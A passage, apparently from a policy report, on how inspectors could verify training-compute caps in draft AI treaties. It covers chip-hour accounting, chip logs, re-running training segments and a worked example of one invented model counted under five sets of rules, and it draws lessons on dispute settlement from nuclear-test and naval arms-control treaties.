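An inspector who has the code and data can repeat the design estimate without relying on the developer's arithmetic. The code shows how many parameters are active, which parts of the model are frozen, and how often the run repeats the data. The data shows the number of tokens and the lengths of the texts. For unusual designs, Baker and colleagues suggest running parts of the program and counting the operations with a software profiler or with counters built into the chips.

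The inspector also has to confirm that the code and data are what they appear to be. Baker and colleagues propose checking that the training code has the usual structure, with a forward pass that produces an error, a backward pass that computes gradients, and a simple rule that updates the parameters. An inspector could run each part separately and replace the backward pass with a version known to be correct.

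The developer could show where a random sample of the data came from, for example by giving its position in a public dataset or the program that generated it. An inspector could also compare the statistics of the text with those of ordinary language or code. Unusual data can be legitimate, so a mismatch would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

These checks confirm how many operations the declared run should have taken, but not whether the same facility also did undeclared training.

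### Accounting for chip-hours

Baker and colleagues propose looking for undeclared work through compute accounting, which compares the total use of a facility's chips with the use that its declared work explains. Electricity meters on each server could record how long the chips were active, and cameras and tamper-evident packaging could protect the meters. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records are another source of evidence about their use. Erben and colleagues note that these records are less valuable if the developer and the cloud company are closely connected.

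In the simplest version, the inspector assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. Suppose a laboratory declares 8 × 10^23 FLOP of 16-bit training, and the meters show 561,000 H100-hours. The figures match if utilisation was 40%. But at 60%, the declared training would have needed only 374,000 hours. The remaining 187,000 hours would be enough for another 4 × 10^23 operations, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^24.

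An honest laboratory with inefficient software could therefore look suspicious. The inspector can narrow the range by running part of the declared program on the same type of chips and measuring its speed. If the program reaches only 40% of the chips' peak speed under good conditions, the declared program accounts for nearly all the hours.

A second version estimates operations from electricity use. The inspector multiplies the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, and adds up the results over time. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation would use roughly 700 megawatt-hours, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment. But the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the amount of data movement, the temperature and the cooling. Baker and colleagues think a model of these effects could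 be fairly precise for a known program. The inspector could then use the meter to help confirm a declared run, but couldn't get a reliable count from it without knowing what the chips were running.

In a third version, the inspector compares patterns of power use and network traffic, which change in characteristic ways during training. The inspector could record the expected pattern by running the declared program on a trusted set of chips, and would count hours with a matching pattern as explained.

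MIRI cites this appendix by Baker and colleagues to support its statement that outsiders can verify a model's total training FLOP, but the appendix is more cautious. It says there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements, and it lists unsolved problems for all three versions.

The paper also deals with thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two months, four times the MIRI cap. The paper's methods may therefore need to be more precise to check the smaller runs that the MIRI draft regulates.

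### Chip logs and re-running parts of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, with the code, data and checkpoints needed to show how training produced those weights. Inspectors would collect the snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each one. The proposal also includes tracking the supply of chips so that inspectors know which ones to sample.

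Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in an undeclared run, the chance that a random sample of n chips misses all of them is about

(1 − f)^n.

If 1% of a facility's chips were involved, a sample of 230 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 459 would have a 99% chance. The calculation assumes that every chip's log is complete and trustworthy.

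Today's chips don't meet that condition. Erben and colleagues write that the technology for Shavit's full system isn't available yet. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features on chips to take another two to five years to develop, so their draft relies on inspectors at the facility until then.

Re-running parts of the training requires less from the chips. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints, starts from the first, and trains on the data the developer says it used between them. If the result closely matches the second checkpoint, the developer's account of that stretch is probably true. Small differences are normal because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which at least part of this variation was small compared with the signs of a false account.

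By the same sampling formula, if the developer had misdescribed 10% of a run's segments, checking 22 random segments would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. For a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, re-running 1% of the training takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which a hundred H100s at 40% utilisation could do in less than three days. To protect the model and the data, the states could use a small cluster that both sides have inspected and guard together.

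A successful re-run shows that the declared operations produced the declared model, while chip-hours limit how much other computation the facility could have run. An inspector needs both, because a developer could describe one run accurately and leave out another.

People can provide evidence that doesn't depend on new hardware. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. A state could start these much sooner than chip-based monitoring, but it is unclear how well they would work. An engineer might know about an undeclared run without knowing its size, so such evidence is better for finding undeclared runs than for correcting a count.

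### Which operations an outsider can measure best

The table ranks four categories from easiest to hardest to measure. The last column gives the rough range of error if the developer provides little beyond the usual evidence.

| Category | Usual evidence | Rough uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | Code, data, checkpoints and chip-hours | Tens of per cent |
| Rollouts | Chip-hours, and saved rollouts if the developer keeps them | A factor of about 4 |
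| Data generation | The finished dataset | A factor of 10 or more |
| Compute of older base models | Weights and test results | A factor of 10 or more |

Parameter updates come first because both estimation methods apply to them and an inspector with the code, data and checkpoints can re-run any stretch.

The compute used for rollouts is harder to estimate from chip-hours, because utilisation in reinforcement learning may be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Saved rollouts largely solve this problem, because the inspector can count their tokens and multiply by twice the number of active parameters. The inspector can then use the matching checkpoint to check a sample of the texts and confirm that the model could have produced them. The developer has to keep the rejected rollouts too, or at least a reliable record of their length.

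Data generation is even harder to check because the finished dataset doesn't show how much text the developer discarded. But if the prompts, the teacher model and the filter still exist, an inspector can repeat the process on a sample. If 100 of 1,000 new answers pass the filter, the true pass rate is probably between 8% and 12%. A sample of that size would easily distinguish a developer who kept one answer in ten from one who kept one in a hundred.

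The compute of older base models comes last because an inspector usually has nothing to re-run and often doesn't know the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating how much compute would normally produce the model's test results. This requires knowing roughly when the developer trained the model. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, a two-year error in the date changes the estimate by a factor of nine.

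If a laboratory trains a base model in a monitored facility after the agreement takes effect, the model would already have a verified compute count, and developers who later build on it could add that count to their own.

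## Counting one model under each rule

Whether a model is legal can depend on which counting rules apply, even when two parties agree on everything the developer did. The example below applies five sets of rules to an invented model whose figures put it close to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### The invented model

After the cap takes effect, a laboratory pre-trains a dense language model with 20 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, using 16-bit arithmetic. About 300 billion of those tokens are synthetic. An older teacher model with 100 billion active parameters generated 1 trillion tokens for the laboratory, and a filter kept 30% of them. The laboratory mixed the kept text evenly into its other data and published none of it.

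The model then generates 1 trillion tokens of rollouts for reinforcement learning, ordinary programs score them, and the laboratory trains the model on 400 billion of those tokens.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 20 billion × 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 8.88 × 10^23 |
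| Rollouts | 2 × 20 billion × 1 trillion | 4 × 10^22 | 9.28 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's data generation | 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 1.128 × 10^24 |

The first three steps total 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP less than the cap, so the model exceeds it only when the teacher's data generation is counted. These figures assume that the chips store all their activations and that the training texts are short enough for the compute used by attention to be negligible.

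### Five verdicts

The rules from the European Commission and the JRC study were written for a notification duty, but the table applies them as if they governed a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Rules | Clause relied on | Total in FLOP | Legal? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, run by run | Articles II.5 to II.9 and IV.1 | 8.4 × 10^23, then 8.8 × 10^22 | Yes | Rollouts belong to the training run, but data generation doesn't |
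| MIRI draft, cumulative | Notes on Article II | 9.28 × 10^23 | Yes | Operations "used to train" a model exclude writing its data |
| Miotti-Wasil draft | Articles I.8 and II.3 | 5.64 × 10^23 | Yes | A 16-bit operation counts as half |
| European Commission | Annex, paragraphs 119, 120 and 125 | 1.128 × 10^24 | No | The broader of its two definitions applies |
| Erben and colleagues | The two inclusion questions and the annex on synthetic data | 9.28 × 10^23 | Yes | All rollouts count, and the hardware estimate agrees |

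### The MIRI draft

If each run is counted separately, the laboratory has used 84% of the cap on pre-training and 88% of the separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Both runs are above 10^22 FLOP, so the laboratory must also report them and get the inspectors' approval. *Article II* and *Article IV* of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website give the same result.

The reinforcement learning run is legal partly because ordinary programs scored the rollouts. If a grader model with 20 billion parameters had processed all of them, it would have added 4 × 10^22 FLOP and brought the run to 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP, above the post-training cap.

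The order of the training data can also affect the result. If the laboratory had saved the synthetic text for the end of pre-training, and most of it was mathematics, an inspector could call that stage domain-specific adaptation and therefore post-training. Training on those 300 billion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the inspector also counted that stage and the reinforcement learning as one run, the total would be 1.24 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be illegal.

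The result for the finished model is the same under the cumulative reading, but less further training is allowed. The laboratory has 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP left, enough to fine-tune on 600 billion more tokens. If each run were counted separately, it could fine-tune on about 830 billion tokens and then start another run of the same size.

An inspector who prefers the cumulative reading could also argue that the teacher's operations were "used to train" the model, which would bring the total to 1.128 × 10^24. That argument is fairly weak because Scher and colleagues list data generation separately from training runs.

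Both readings also assume that any 32-bit additions within the 16-bit arithmetic count only once. If they counted double, pre-training alone could come to 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The Miotti-Wasil draft

Under a literal reading of the Miotti-Wasil draft, this model's total is zero, so the table counts each 16-bit operation as half a 32-bit one. It includes all four steps because the compute "required to develop" the model plausibly covers writing its training data. The total is half of 1.128 × 10^24, or 5.64 × 10^23 FLOP. If every operation counted once, the model would be illegal.

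The table leaves out the teacher's own training, which the draft has no rule for. If that training took 6 × 10^24 16-bit operations, including it would raise the converted total to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table also leaves out the compute used to answer users, although the draft's definition of compute mentions running models. If that compute counted, the model would cross the cap after processing about 22 trillion input and output tokens for its users, so a popular model could become illegal through use alone.

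Even a count of 5.64 × 10^23 FLOP is 564 times the Danger Threshold, so the laboratory would have to show that it follows the required safeguards, a duty it would not have under the literal reading.

### The European Commission's rules

Only the European Commission's rule puts the total above the cap, because it includes the compute used to generate text that the laboratory later filtered out. Generating the 300 billion tokens that the laboratory kept took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting only those tokens would give a total of 9.88 × 10^23, just under the cap. The 700 billion discarded tokens add another 1.4 × 10^23, which brings the total to 1.128 × 10^24.

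With the rest of the training unchanged, the teacher could generate at most 360 billion tokens before the total reached the cap. To get 300 billion usable tokens, the laboratory would need a filter that kept at least 83% of the text.

It could also publish the synthetic data. The total would then fall back to 9.28 × 10^23 if the exclusion for publicly accessible data covers everything the teacher generated. If the discarded tokens stayed private and still counted, the total would be 1.068 × 10^24 and the model would remain illegal. The guidelines don't address that case.

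The table uses the Commission's broader definition of training compute, which suits a ban better. Under the narrower definition, the total would be 8.88 × 10^23 FLOP if rollouts don't count, and the model would be legal.

Under the actual AI Act, the difference would hardly matter for this model, because both totals are well above 10^23 FLOP and well below 10^25. The Commission gives a language model trained on broad text with 10^24 FLOP as an example of a model that is likely to be general-purpose. The laboratory's model would probably also count as general-purpose, and it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk.

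### The JRC study's rules

Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the teacher's data generation doesn't count, and the discarded rollouts may not. Counting only the 400 billion tokens used for training would lower the total from 9.28 × 10^23 to 9.04 × 10^23, which wouldn't change the verdict.

The exemption from detailed record-keeping doesn't change the total either. Reinforcement learning accounts for 9.5% of it, so the laboratory could skip detailed records for that stage but would still have to count its compute. Leaving it out would reduce the total to 8.4 × 10^23.

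The figures above come only from the model's design, and the study's second estimate, based on the chips, could put the model over the cap. If the two estimates are combined with a geometric mean, the average exceeds the cap when the hardware estimate is more than about 16% above the design estimate. A gap of that size is quite possible, since the hardware estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 10% to 24% above the simple design formula. If the hardware estimate were higher by a factor of 1.4, the average gap in the study, the geometric mean would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

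### Recomputed activations and attention

If the laboratory repeats the entire forward pass to save memory, pre-training rises from 8.4 × 10^23 to 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is the same, but its pre-training alone now appears to exceed the MIRI draft's main cap.

Full recomputation would also bring the reinforcement learning run to 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the post-training cap. If each run is counted separately, pre-training exceeds its cap when the laboratory repeats more than about 57% of the forward pass. Under the cumulative reading, repeating about a quarter of it throughout training is enough to cause a breach.

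The European Commission expressly excludes recomputation, and Erben and colleagues use a design formula that omits it. Under the Miotti-Wasil draft, counting it in full would raise the converted total to 7.1 × 10^23, which the draft would still allow.

Attention is a less obvious problem. A model of this size might have 48 layers, each 6,000 numbers wide. Dividing the text length by twelve times that width gives the approximate share of operations that attention adds, as the test in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper implies. For texts of 8,000 tokens, that share is 11%. Pre-training then takes about 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 8.4 × 10^23, and the total for pre-training and reinforcement learning becomes about 1.02 × 10^24. The model would be legal if each run were counted separately, but not if the runs were added together.

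Those extra operations do happen, so they belong in a count of operations performed. But Erben and colleagues recommend the more detailed formula only for much longer texts, so a developer following their advice could honestly report 9.28 × 10^23 operations.

### A margin of 30%

Under the Commission's 30% margin, if a model's reported compute is 9.28 × 10^23 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.5 × 10^23 to 1.21 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap lies inside that range, so the report can't show whether the model is legal.

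The total of 1.128 × 10^24 is also inconclusive. Its range of 7.9 × 10^23 to 1.47 × 10^24 includes values below the limit, so the laboratory might be accused of a breach it didn't commit. With a 30% margin, only a reported total below about 7.7 × 10^23 or above about 1.43 × 10^24 shows whether the laboratory exceeded the limit. Among the five rows, only the Miotti-Wasil draft's total falls outside that band.

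To confirm that a total of 9.28 × 10^23 FLOP is legal, the parties would need an estimate with a margin of error below about 7.7%. Estimates from chip-hours are rarely that precise without good utilisation records. If the laboratory's chip-hours give that total at 40% utilisation, an inspector who assumes 44% gets 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Which rules changed the verdict

The table compares totals with and without each rule, ordered from the largest effect to the smallest. The baseline differs from rule to rule because some rules matter only when another applies. For example, converting 16-bit operations changes the verdict only if the compute the teacher model used to generate data also counts.

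| Rule applied | Total without it | Total with it | Change in FLOP | Verdict changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each 16-bit operation as half | 1.128 × 10^24 | 5.64 × 10^23 | −5.64 × 10^23 | Yes, to legal |
| Count full recomputation throughout training | 9.28 × 10^23 | 1.224 × 10^24 | +2.96 × 10^23 | Yes, to illegal |
| Count all the teacher's data generation | 9.28 × 10^23 | 1.128 × 10^24 | +2 × 10^23 | Yes, to illegal |
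| Count discarded synthetic text as well as kept text | 9.88 × 10^23 | 1.128 × 10^24 | +1.4 × 10^23 | Yes, to illegal |
| Count attention in pre-training on 8,000-token texts | 9.28 × 10^23 | 1.02 × 10^24 | +9.3 × 10^22 | Yes, to illegal |
| Add reinforcement learning to pre-training | 8.4 × 10^23 | 9.28 × 10^23 | +8.8 × 10^22 | No |
| Count rollouts as well as updates | 8.88 × 10^23 | 9.28 × 10^23 | +4 × 10^22 | No |

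The last two rules make no difference here only because pre-training stopped at 7 trillion tokens. With 10% more data, pre-training would take 9.24 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the updates would bring the total to 9.72 × 10^23, which is still legal, but adding the rollouts as well would bring it to 1.012 × 10^24. The model would then be illegal under the cumulative reading of the MIRI draft but legal if each run is counted separately.

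## Settling a disputed count

When two states reach different totals for the same training run, a treaty needs a way to decide which total applies. The MIRI draft has a procedure with short deadlines, but the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself. The Miotti-Wasil draft leaves the matter to negotiation. Neither draft states a margin of error or specifies whether a run's legality depends on the estimate made before training or on the final count. Arms control negotiators dealt with similar problems with explosions, warships and bombers, and treaty drafters could borrow some of their solutions.

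### Disputes under the MIRI draft

Under Article XI, a state that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate. The Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

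Five days is long enough to re-run a small sample of the training. But nothing in Article XI stops the run while the states argue, and in five days a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would perform another 1.7 × 10^23 operations, a sixth of the cap.

Article IV requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. This works if everyone agrees on the count. Suppose the state hosting the run counts 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP and its accuser counts 1.13 × 10^24. By its own count, the host has discovered no breach, and the accuser can't halt a run on another state's territory. The technical body can order a pause only if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A drafter could extend that power to disputed counts. The laboratory could save a checkpoint and continue later, so a five-day pause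 would do little more than delay the run.

Which count prevails depends on when the dispute arises. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, so the stricter count prevails. Afterwards, the Council needs consensus for any "proactive" decision, and its initial members are the United States and China. The draft doesn't define "proactive", but ordering a state to give up hardware surely qualifies. A penalty against either country would therefore need that country's own vote, so the more lenient count would prevail. If a third country is accused, the two Council members decide without it.

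Article XII allows the accuser to take protective actions on credible evidence before there is a ruling, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling.

The procedure for changing the rules also has gaps. The technical body proposes changes to technical definitions, and any Council member can veto them. If inaction poses a security risk, the body's Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General can't change the definition of a FLOP this way. If developers found a trick that halved their count, the Director-General could halve the cap but couldn't immediately close the loophole, and the lower cap would also bind developers who didn't use the trick.

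The draft also has no rule for runs already under way when a threshold changes. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation need about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, so a run could start legally and become illegal before it finishes. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only Council members vote.

In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the agency can extend its thirty-day review of a planned run any number of times, though a state may appeal against excessive delay. The Council can waive the cap for activities considered safe if two-thirds of its members (ten of 15) vote to do so. A state with a borderline medical model might find it easier to get this waiver than to win a dispute over how the model's training compute is counted.

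### Disputes under the Miotti-Wasil draft

The Miotti-Wasil draft directs states to consult each other and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, in accordance with Article 33 of the UN Charter. That article lists methods such as mediation, arbitration and going to court, but the states have to agree on one. The draft sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to halt a disputed training run in the meantime.

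The parties could also discuss counting rules at their yearly review in Geneva, but the draft has no voting procedure and no article on amendments. It does commit the parties to negotiate in good faith to create an agency that would adjust the thresholds. Until that agency exists, a month-long training run could easily finish before the parties settle a disagreement over how to count its compute.

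### The estimate and the final count

In both drafts, the final count is the better basis for deciding whether a run broke the cap. The MIRI draft bans any run "exceeding" the cap, and calls for an estimate only as part of the report made before the run. But if inspectors approve a run estimated at 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP and it finishes at 1.02 × 10^24, the laboratory could argue that it did what the inspectors had approved. The draft doesn't specify whether their approval protects it.

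Judging a breach by the estimate alone would give laboratories a reason to submit low estimates, but judging it by the final count alone could put an honest laboratory in serious breach because of a planning error. Estimates improve as training approaches. Erben and colleagues describe very high uncertainty three to twelve months beforehand, when a developer is planning its infrastructure, and high confidence in the last two weeks before training, when it has committed its chips and fixed its configuration.

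A workable rule would use both the laboratory's declared estimate and the final count. The estimate would become a ceiling for that run, and the laboratory would need new approval to exceed it. The final count would decide whether the run broke the cap. A developer can stop a run before it exceeds the ceiling, but the model may perform worse, because developers usually plan for the corrections to the parameters to shrink toward the end of training. The laboratory therefore has a good reason to plan for a total safely below the ceiling.

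The EU already gives forecasts legal effect. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't begun. Under this rule, a wrong forecast leads to an unnecessary or late notification.

### What a margin of error permits

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) require a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30%. This margin doesn't raise the notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP presumably still has to notify, even though the true total might be below the threshold.

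The effect of a margin of error depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the true total can be up to 30% above or below the reported one, an accuser who must prove a breach needs a reported total above about 1.43 × 10^24, while a developer who must prove compliance needs one below about 7.7 × 10^23. The effective limit is therefore almost twice as high when the burden is on the accuser.

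The MIRI draft divides the burden of proof between developers and states but doesn't set a margin for measurement error. Before a training run, the developer must convince both inspectors. After the run, a state can take protective action on "credible evidence", a much lower standard than proof that the total exceeded the cap by more than the measurement error.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

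Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, estimates could also differ from final figures, because engineers can't predict a bomb's exact yield. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in July 1974, and it entered into force in December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. Both countries nevertheless declared that they had complied since 1976.

That year, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, set out the American position in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. The United States would draw no distinction between "actual" and "design" yield, and would test bombs designed for up to the full 150 kilotons. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. Scowcroft told the American ambassador not to commit to any particular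 size of breach.

The allowance was necessary under that policy because, if errors were equally likely in either direction, a bomb designed for exactly 150 kilotons would exceed the limit about half the time. The allowance appears in a statement of understanding sent to the US Senate with the treaty, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*.

A compute treaty could include a similar but narrower allowance. A laboratory that watches its total rise toward the cap can stop, so it has little excuse for exceeding it. The allowance should cover only errors discovered afterwards, such as faulty chip logs. The treaty should also state the largest error it covers, because two states that distrust each other are unlikely to agree on what "slight" means once one has accused the other.

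The treaty's worst disputes were about measurement. Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of violations. It also criticised the estimates' uncertainty of about a factor of two, which could make a legal 150-kiloton test look like a 300-kiloton one.

Many of the accusations rested on a faulty conversion of seismic signals into explosive yields. Rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than rock under the American site in Nevada, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal. Evernden and Marsh concluded in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that failing to account properly for such differences had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false claims of cheating. In their history of the later negotiations, van der Vink and Paine argue that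 opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty and then presented it as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring.

A wrong assumption about utilisation could distort a compute count. If an inspector assumes 45%, based on an efficient data centre at home, but the foreign laboratory achieved only 35%, the inspector will overestimate the total by 29%. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in estimating nuclear test yields by measuring explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. Before a compute treaty takes effect, its parties could train the same small model on a jointly inspected cluster and compare their counts.

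The 1990 protocol to the treaty allowed seismic and on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Hydrodynamic measurement, the on-site method, calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave spreads through the rock. The planned yield determined whether the other side could measure a test, but the test's legality depended on its actual yield. The same division would suit AI training, with the estimated compute determining whether a run could be measured and the final count determining whether it was legal.

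The protocol also counted two or more explosions as a single test, and added their yields together, if they all took place within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. Neither AI draft has such a precise rule for where one training run ends and another begins.

According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the Ford administration negotiated a companion treaty in 1976 to cover peaceful nuclear explosions. It limited a group of explosions to 150 kilotons in total unless the other side could identify each explosion and determine its yield. In that case, the group could reach 1.5 megatons, with each explosion still limited to 150 kilotons. A compute treaty could treat a search over hundreds of small models the same way. The models' operations would count toward one total unless the developer's records let inspectors count each model separately and confirm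 that nothing passed between them. Even then, a higher cap would apply to the whole search.

The comparison has limits. The superpowers disagreed about how to measure yield, a physical quantity that both could define, but parties to a compute treaty may also disagree about which operations to count. A foreign state also has no signal comparable to seismic waves, which cross borders, for estimating the number of operations in a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering, which would measure compute directly, doesn't yet exist at a standard good enough for governance.

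Better measurement didn't end every dispute over nuclear tests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2020 US State Department finding that Russia had conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, which raised concerns about whether it had met its duty to notify under the treaty. That dispute is about which small experiments a state has to declare, and a dispute about training runs near 10^22 FLOP would likewise be about which runs a state has to declare.

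### Standard displacement

The Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for inspections, but it defined precisely what counted toward its limits. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and defined a ton as 2,240 pounds to distinguish it from the slightly lighter metric ton. Its "standard displacement" left out fuel because navies that operated far from home needed more of it, and counting it would have forced them to give up armour or guns.

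Excluding fuel was reasonable because extra fuel let a ship sail farther without making its guns more powerful. Leaving out recomputed activations is similar, since repeating a forward pass doesn't make a model more capable. Leaving out synthetic data generation is harder to justify, because the data can improve the model a great deal.

The treaty also let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing capital ships to protect them against air and submarine attack. The US Navy relied on this allowance for the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers. The MIRI draft's separate limit for post-training could cause similar disputes over which models it covers.

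A clear definition of displacement didn't prevent cheating in naval treaties. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth. Still, an inspector with access to a dry dock can measure a finished ship's hull and calculate its displacement, but a finished AI model doesn't contain a reliable record of the operations used to train it. A compute treaty therefore has to require records during training, possibly before any dispute arises.

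### One warhead per bomber

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles but assigned one warhead to each deployed heavy bomber, whatever it could carry. Bombers aren't normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so inspectors would usually have found nothing to count. A B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles, so 50 of them counted as 50 warheads even though they could have carried 1,000.

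The number was a political choice. The earlier START I treaty had counted most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles as carrying ten warheads each, and most of their Soviet counterparts as carrying eight. Negotiators could accept a low figure partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled, which makes them less suitable for a surprise attack.

A compute treaty could assign fixed values to operations that nobody can measure, such as those used to generate an old synthetic dataset, so that both sides get the same total. Nuclear arms treaties have similarly counted each bomber as a fixed number of warheads. Bombers are large, expensive and easy to count, which limits how many uncounted warheads they can carry. A dataset, however, can contain trillions of tokens, and its maker may have discarded many times more. A single value per dataset would therefore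 be useless, and the value would have to rise with the number of tokens.

### Writing a detailed annex

The MIRI draft leaves many technical details to annexes, and counting rules would fit there. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires less approval for technical changes than for full amendments, so an annex can be easier to update than the treaty. Developers would know the rules before training, and inspectors from rival states would have less room to interpret them differently.

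However, an annex can quickly become outdated. Erben and colleagues consider it impractical to write many specific rules for individual techniques, because new techniques can appear within a year. They also warn that each definition encourages developers to design methods that technically comply with it but defeat its purpose.

Worked examples would make an annex more durable. The parties could describe a dozen invented models, including one with merged branches and one with a teacher, and agree on the compute total for each. If a developer later used a method the annex didn't mention, inspectors could compare it with the closest example. Agreeing on the examples would also reveal disagreements before they affected a real model's count.

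### Giving a technical body power to interpret

A technical body could answer questions about new methods within days, while renegotiating an annex might take years. The MIRI draft gives one division of its technical body the power to "interpret and clarify" which research is restricted, but no equivalent power over FLOP counts. A drafter could fill this gap by copying those words into the article on training.

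Erben and colleagues favour a permanent expert body for adjusting thresholds, because it would build up experience and notice changes between formal reviews. They acknowledge that companies could face unexpected decisions or time their disclosures to influence the body. They suggest minimum periods between adjustments as one source of stability. Each interpretation of a counting rule should also apply only to training runs that start after its publication, unless the developer deliberately withheld information.

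States may resist giving experts this much power. Finke raises this objection to letting an expert council decide when to relax an AI agreement, because governments may disagree with the council and see its role as a limit on their sovereignty. The veto in the MIRI draft protects the United States and China from interpretations they oppose, but it also lets either country preserve a loophole that benefits it. As a compromise, an interpretation could take effect for a fixed period, such as six months, before a veto could end it.

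Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability in deciding when to relax the limits, but verifiability should come first in counting operations. Compute is only a rough proxy for capability, so it is more important that both sides get the same total than that the total captures every contribution to the model.

### Counting operations by default

A treaty could count every operation performed to train a model unless the annex excludes it. A developer with a new method would then have a reason to ask for an exclusion before training. If the treaty instead listed the operations that count, the same developer would have a reason to keep quiet about any operations missing from it.

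The rule would overcount at first. A developer might have to include harmless operations until the technical body excluded them, which could push a useful model over the cap and make it illegal. The parties would also need to decide which operations were performed "to train a model". They could presume that all work on a declared training cluster belongs to the declared run, and let the developer show otherwise from its logs. This presumption would work less well for rollouts and synthetic data generated elsewhere, which would need separate records.

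This is stricter than Erben and colleagues' version of inclusion by default, which would be easier to apply but would leave out most synthetic data.

### Assigning fixed values

For synthetic data without records, the treaty could add a fixed number of operations for each synthetic token used in training. Suppose a student model trains on 300 billion of these tokens. A teacher model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 operations to generate one token, so adding that number for each token would add 6 × 10^22 FLOP in total. If the parties assumed that the developer kept only one token in ten, the fixed number would be 2 × 10^12 operations per token, and the total added would be 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

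If the model's other training used 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the lower value would bring its total to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the higher value would bring it to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The parties would therefore have to negotiate the value as carefully as the cap. A low value would encourage developers to discard their records, while a high one would penalize small laboratories that bought data in good faith.

It would make sense to set a high default value but let developers replace it with a lower figure they can prove, which would give them a reason to keep good records. An exception for small amounts of undocumented data would protect laboratories that collected ordinary web pages without knowing which ones a model had written.

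### A tolerance or a lower cap

A stated tolerance reduces false accusations but lets more violations through. Suppose a treaty caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector's estimates follow a bell curve around the true total, with a standard deviation of 10%. One laboratory has stayed within the cap by using 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and another has exceeded it by using 1.15 × 10^24. The table shows how often the inspector would get each case wrong.

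| Tolerance above the cap | Legal laboratory accused | Illegal laboratory missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 6% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 67% |

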